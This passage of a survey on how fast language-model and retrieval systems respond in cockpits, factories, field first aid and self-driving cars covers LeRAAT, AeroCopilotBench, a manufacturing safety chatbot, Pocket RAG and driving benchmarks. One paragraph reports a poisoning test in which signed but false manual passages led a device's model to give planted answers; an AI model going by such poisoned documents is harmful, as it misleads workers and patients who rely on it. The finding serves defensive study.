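The legal and general-purpose products in the previous section serve people at desks, who can wait ten seconds and then open the source. Researchers have also built prototypes for people flying aircraft, working with machines or treating patients, who have to respond as quickly as the situation requires. Few of these prototypes both retrieve documents and have published response times, so some of the evidence below comes from systems that don't search documents.

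### A search that starts when a warning sounds

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connected a language model to a flight simulator in which pilots flew an Airbus A320neo. The program stays in the background until the aircraft raises a warning or the pilot asks a question. It then sends the flight data and the messages from the aircraft's monitoring system to a server, which uses them to search the aircraft's manuals and aviation rules. The server adds the ten closest chunks to the prompt, along with the flight data and the weather and runways at nearby airports. GPT-4o writes a short recommendation, which appears in a window in the cockpit.

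Searching with the aircraft's own messages saves the pilot from typing and probably improves the search, because the messages are likely to use the manual's terms. In Rossi and colleagues' tests on ship manuals, the system found the right chunk about twice as often when questions used the manuals' wording. Searching with an alarm from compressor 3 could also help, since the alarm would include the machine's number, which a technician might forget to type.

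Three professional pilots tried the system in two simulated emergencies. In one, the fuel in the two wings became unbalanced during a flight from Miami to San Francisco, and the system identified a possible leak and ranked airports for diversion. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in poor weather. The system advised the pilot to land anyway, because more aircraft systems might fail if the flight continued.

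All three pilots valued the suggestions about where to divert. But these suggestions depend mostly on live data about the aircraft's position, the weather and the runways rather than on the manuals, so the pilots' praise is weak evidence that retrieval helped. They also wanted to speak to the system instead of typing.

Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster than those who didn't. Only three pilots took part, so the smaller group had at most one pilot in each emergency, and the paper doesn't report how long the pilots or the system took. An airliner on final approach covers roughly 70 meters a second, so it would travel about 700 meters during a ten-second wait. The researchers were preparing a larger, quantitative study with pilots of small aircraft. To show that retrieval helps, such a study would have to time the answers and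 compare them with the checklists pilots already carry.

### Emergency procedures from memory

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in simulated emergencies in two small aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. The models operated the cockpit switches while an imaginary captain flew. They were told to recall the emergency procedures in the aircraft's handbook and could not consult them. Each model made three attempts at each of 73 tasks, such as restarting an engine or putting out an electrical fire. A run succeeded only if the model completed every required item and never broke one of the handbook's safety rules, even briefly.

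The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of tasks. The weakest model succeeded in 12.3% of runs. In two thirds of failed runs across all models, the model achieved the critical result but left some other required item undone.

Some of the errors were sensible in general but wrong for the particular aircraft. During an engine fire in the Piper, the handbook calls for opening the cowl flap, which lets air through the engine compartment. Of the four models whose written reasoning Yuan and colleagues examined, three closed the flap to starve the fire of air. All four sometimes opened the Cessna's cabin vents to clear smoke while the fire warning was still on, although the handbook allows this only once the fire is out. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro left the standby battery on, so the simulated fire kept burning. The model checked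 the warning five times, reasoned that the light might stay on until a reset, then restored the power and ended the run.

The relevant handbook page contradicts each of these decisions, so retrieval is worth trying. A more capable model may not be enough. On the 20 tasks from the four scenarios where several models shared such mistaken reasons, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 80% on tasks that were about equally hard for weaker models. If the handbook raised that 40% to 80%, the model's overall success rate would rise from 72.6% to about 84%.

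That gain is hypothetical, because no model in the experiment had the handbook. The researchers reviewed 557 failed runs and found a stated reason that conflicted with the handbook in 39.1%. Inconsistency was more common, at 54.4%. Typically, a model left out a step without explanation, although it had carried out that step in another run of the same scenario. Such a model apparently already knows the step. A checklist in the prompt might still remind it, as checklists do for people, but the model could also skip an item on the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro received a correct fire warning and explained it away, and it might do the same with a retrieved page. The search could also return the procedure for a different aircraft. Running the same 73 tasks with the correct pages in the prompt, and again with a real search, would distinguish between these possibilities.

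The experiment also leaves out time pressure. The simulated cockpit changes only when the model moves a control, so a fire doesn't spread while the model generates a response. GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 13.4 turns per run, which would take more than a minute at five seconds a turn. The Cessna handbook prints the most urgent steps in bold for pilots to memorize, presumably because there is no time to look them up.

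### A factory chatbot that leaves out emergency stops

*A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (Singh, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that searches US safety regulations, other official guidance and the manuals for a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. Workers can type a question, speak it or upload a photograph.

The researchers compared six search methods, two small versions of GPT-5, and prompts with three or seven retrieved chunks, which made 24 combinations. They tested each combination on 60 questions about the robot arm and measured the time from the question to the end of the answer. The table shows averages over the two models and the two prompt sizes.

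| Search method | Correct answers | Mean time to full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search on a local index | 71% | 6.1 s |
| OpenAI's search by meaning | 77% | 8.1 s |
| OpenAI's keyword search | 77% | 8.6 s |
| Vector similarity in an online database | 68% | 11.6 s |
| Graph search favoring varied passages | 62% | 15.4 s |
| Graph search adding connected passages | 50% | 15.0 s |

The graph methods, which use links between related passages to find more context, were the slowest and least accurate, so a designer could drop them without trading accuracy for speed. The larger model was more accurate but slower than the smaller one, answering 73% of the questions correctly in an average of 12.0 seconds, compared with 62% in 9.5 seconds. Using seven chunks instead of three added 0.4 seconds and made no clear difference to accuracy.

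Singh and colleagues chose the combination with the highest accuracy, 86.66%, which took about ten seconds. That is 52 correct answers out of 60, and with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be between 76% and 93%. It is probably lower than 86.66%, because they picked the best of 24 combinations on the same questions they used to report its accuracy. A language model graded the answers. Eleven experts, none of them a front-line machine operator, later compared the two leading combinations on ten questions. They judged only which answer was closer to the reference, so their comparison doesn't give an error rate.

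The researchers open the paper by stating that safety guidance must be fast because hazards can develop within seconds. After measuring the chatbot's delays, they limit it to training and general guidance. They exclude emergency stops and lock-out/tag-out (cutting off and locking a machine's energy) because these need a response within seconds or less.

The exclusion is clearly right for emergency stops, because a worker whose sleeve is caught in a lathe needs a button within reach, however good the chatbot is. For lock-out, the main reason for the exclusion is that the chatbot got 8 of 60 questions wrong. Speed matters less there, because workers normally lock a machine before they start a repair and can wait ten seconds. The technician's shutdown of compressor 3 may well be part of a lock-out, which would put her question outside the intended use even without an emergency. She could still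 type it in, and the chatbot might well answer, because the collection includes the lock-out regulations.

### First aid without a network

A remote worksite or a disaster area may have no connection to a large model on a server. In *Pocket RAG*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put a complete retrieval system on a 2023 Samsung phone, with World Health Organization (WHO) emergency care manuals as its documents. A keyword filter first reduces thousands of chunks to fewer than 50, and an embedding model ranks those. The program then deletes the sentences that seem least relevant to the question, which shortens the prompt by 20% to 40%.

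The first version took 14.2 seconds to produce its first token. Processing the prompt in blocks, instead of one token at a time, reduced this to 4.8 seconds. Deleting sentences and storing the attention keys and values in a more compact form reduced it further to 3.7 seconds. The phone then generated about 34 tokens a second, so a 100-token answer would take about 6.7 seconds in total. It might take longer in the field, because phones slow down when they get hot, as the researchers note.

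Kang and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from a WHO manual on physical emergencies. Retrieval with reranking raised the score of Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, from 80.5% to 90.0%, and using a different embedding model raised it to 94.5%. Llama3 1B improved from 31.0%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, to 62.5%. On 200 questions about psychological first aid, Qwen3 0.6B improved from 89.0% to 97.0%.

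These are large gains, but the conditions were favorable. The questions came from the kind of manual the phone searches, so the answer was nearly always there, and the model only had to pick it from four options. The settings listed for the accuracy tests also don't include deleting sentences. The results therefore don't establish whether this step removes anything important, such as a warning not to move the patient, which may share few words with a question about bleeding.

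The researchers consider the speed acceptable for "non-immediate phases" of emergency care, a distinction close to the one the FDA makes for advice to clinicians. A person who has stopped the bleeding can use the phone to find out what to watch for while waiting for an ambulance, but the response is too slow for someone whose patient isn't breathing and needs resuscitation immediately.

Smaller hardware makes the wait much longer. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, whose test of similarity scores is described earlier, also timed complete answers on their Raspberry Pi. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 and compared one, three and five retrieved passages for the middle size. The unanswerable questions below are about topics the documents cover.

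| Model size and passages | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 3 passages | 27% | 47% | 10 s |
| 3 billion, 1 passage | 45% | 80% | 8 s |
| 3 billion, 3 passages | 75% | 66% | 22 s |
| 3 billion, 5 passages | 52% | 68% | 36 s |
| 7 billion, 3 passages | 75% | 71% | 50 s |

The search took a median of 0.72 seconds. With three or more passages, reading the prompt accounted for 89% to 95% of the model's time. Going from three passages to five added 14 seconds and lowered accuracy by 23 points, even though the right passage was among the first three as often as among the first five. Answers were limited to 64 tokens. The 3-billion-parameter model would need about 36 seconds to write a 200-token shutdown procedure, and the largest model about 77, on top of the time to read the prompt.

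Somebody has to carry new manuals to a disconnected device as files, and an old file can arrive by mistake or by malice. The researchers found that the device could still install an outdated collection after checking its digital signature and confirming that nobody had altered its contents. Adding a version number and an expiry date to the checks prevented this, and the complete check took less than 5 milliseconds. A plant could use this to keep a superseded shutdown procedure off a technician's tablet.

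Such a check cannot show whether the manual is accurate. When the researchers added false passages to a collection and signed it properly, the device accepted it. The model, which had previously answered all 30 targeted questions correctly, then got none of them right and gave the planted answer to 14. Someone who knows the machines therefore has to review the documents before anyone signs them.

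### What a car does while the model is thinking

The most recent timing measurements for vehicles involve no document retrieval. They are still informative because adding retrieved text to the same prompts would normally make a system slower.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a safety layer for self-driving programs. When rules reject every path the driving program proposes, a model that interprets camera images chooses a recovery maneuver. To measure the delay, the researchers sent 20 saved traffic situations to each of three models. The distances below are for a car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 meters a second.

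| Model | Median delay | Distance covered | 95th-percentile delay | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.36 s | 61 m | 6.82 s | 95 m |
| Opus 5 | 4.69 s | 65 m | 6.39 s | 89 m |
| Qwen3.5 9B, run locally | 8.89 s | 123 m | 9.68 s | 134 m |

With only 20 requests per model, the 95th percentile depends on the one or two slowest requests, so it is a rough estimate of tail latency.

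In simulated driving, the safety layer raised the share of routes that one driving program completed successfully from 63.4% to 83.4%. But the simulator paused during each recovery request, so other cars and pedestrians stopped moving until the model responded. *AutoAgent0* states that the improvement therefore doesn't show that the layer would protect a car during a real delay of the same length.

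In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four general-purpose models drove a Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a parking lot, at no more than 3.5 meters a second. Each model received a camera image and sent back a steering angle, a speed and a duration. The car carried out that command while the model computed the next one, and braked if the command ran out before the next one arrived. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake.

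The median time from a model's previous action to its next driving command was 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.5 for Grok 4.6 and 22.2 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's car typically moved about 4 meters between the last image the model saw and the moment its command took effect. Astra completed the 127-meter course on its second attempt, in just under five minutes, and no other model got past 45% of the course. Each model had only one session of up to three attempts, so the ranking could easily change.

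Both delay and misjudgment caused failures. In eight of the eleven attempts, the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on, a mistake that a faster model could also make. The two problems combined in Fable's best attempt. Fable ordered a gentle right turn 20 seconds after its last image, when the car needed a sharp one, and the safety driver had to brake.

### Keeping slow steps out of the control loop

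A system can use a slow model alongside a fast process without making the process wait for it. In *AutoAgent0*, a small controller steers the car along the current path and takes about 3 milliseconds per step. Checking a batch of proposed paths against the rules takes a median of 79 milliseconds. The system calls the slow model only when every proposed path fails the check. The model picks from 15 prepared maneuvers, such as backing up or passing on the left, and the system checks the resulting path against the rules before the car follows it. If no maneuver passes, the car brakes.

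When the car could only brake in response to a rejected path, it completed 74.0% of routes successfully, with 0.05 collisions per route. With the adviser, success rose to 83.4%, but collisions rose to 0.145 per route. The adviser helped the car get past obstacles, but braking alone was better at preventing collisions. Similarly, in a plant, an automatic cut-off that stops compressor 3 when it gets too hot is probably safer than a model that looks for a way to keep it running.

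Advice can also go out of date before it arrives. Ramabadran and colleagues first tried to hide the delay by having the software adjust each planned path to the car's new position. This made errors harder to trace, so the final version labels each image with its age and lets the model account for the delay. The technician's system could similarly record the temperature when she asks her question and warn her if it has changed significantly by the time the answer appears.

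Engineers can often do the retrieval in advance. LeRAAT searches after the warning sounds, but the possible warnings are known beforehand. They could search for each warning, confirm that the search finds the right page and store that page under the warning's code. Displaying it would then take a fraction of a second. If a plant has 400 alarm codes and an engineer spends 15 minutes on each, the work takes 100 hours, a tenth of the time needed to grade 30,000 test answers. The plant has to repeat the work for any page that changes. Several failures at once may also call for a procedure that nobody prepared, and a live search could still help with those cases and with follow-up questions.

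A fallback covers the times when the adviser is late. Suppose harm occurs at time *T* if nobody acts, and the fallback takes time *F* to work. The system can wait for advice only until

*D* = *T* − *F*

and must then start the fallback. Take a car at 50 km/h with an obstacle 60 meters ahead. Hard braking at 8 meters per second squared takes about 12 meters, so the car has 48 meters, or 3.5 seconds, before it must brake. GPT-6 Astra's median of 4.36 seconds is too long. If the obstacle is 120 meters away, the car has 7.8 seconds. Most requests would finish in time, and the brake covers the rest.

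*Agentic Driving Coach* uses the model's longest measured delay as its deadline. This deadline is usable only if it is shorter than *D*, which depends on the road.

When a system gives advice, the time a person needs to act on it also counts. If compressor 3 will suffer damage in 60 seconds, the emergency shutdown takes 10 seconds, and the technician needs 30 seconds to read the answer and act on it, the system has 20 seconds to respond. The factory chatbot would usually be fast enough, but the Raspberry Pi running its middle-sized model with three passages would usually be too slow.

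The fallback also has to be safe in the situation where it is used. Braking is a reasonable default in a parking lot, but it can cause a collision on a busy freeway, and an aircraft on final approach can't stop at all. Even in the parking lot, a model that let its commands expire had more trouble with the turns, because the Corolla's steering took a median of 4.0 seconds to reach most of a requested change from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling. The fallback also didn't catch every problem, since a command lasts at least five seconds, long enough to drive over a line of cones. The safety driver ended all ten failed attempts by braking.

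### Average speed and individual steps

Putting a slow model beside a fast controller can make the timing look better than it is. The published figures for DriveMind, another driving system, average a language-model call of about 3 seconds over 100 control steps, or 30 milliseconds per step. If the car needs a new control signal every 50 milliseconds and the rest of the work takes 10, the average total is 40 milliseconds per step, and the system appears to meet its deadline.

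If the controller waits for the call, 99 of the 100 steps take 10 milliseconds and one takes 3.01 seconds. During that step, a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 meters without a new control signal. If the call runs in the background, every step can be on time, but the advice is at least 3 seconds old when it arrives. Both designs have the same average, so the average doesn't show which one the car has. A useful test would record when each step finishes and how old the advice is at that moment.

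The language-based planners in RAD-LAD, another driving system, are faster. They run at about 10 Hz, producing a new plan every tenth of a second. At 50 km/h, the car moves only 1.4 meters between plans. The delays of several seconds in the other tests are therefore specific to particular models and setups, and they don't rule out language models for every task with a short deadline. However, 10 Hz is an average, and a safety case would need the delay of the slowest plans.

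Retrieval would be hard to fit into a tenth of a second. In the *RAGMark* tests, the retrieved text alone delayed the first token by more than that, even on data-center hardware. A planner that fast could use documents only if another part of the system had already found them and reduced them to something short, such as a speed limit or a rule about which lane to use.
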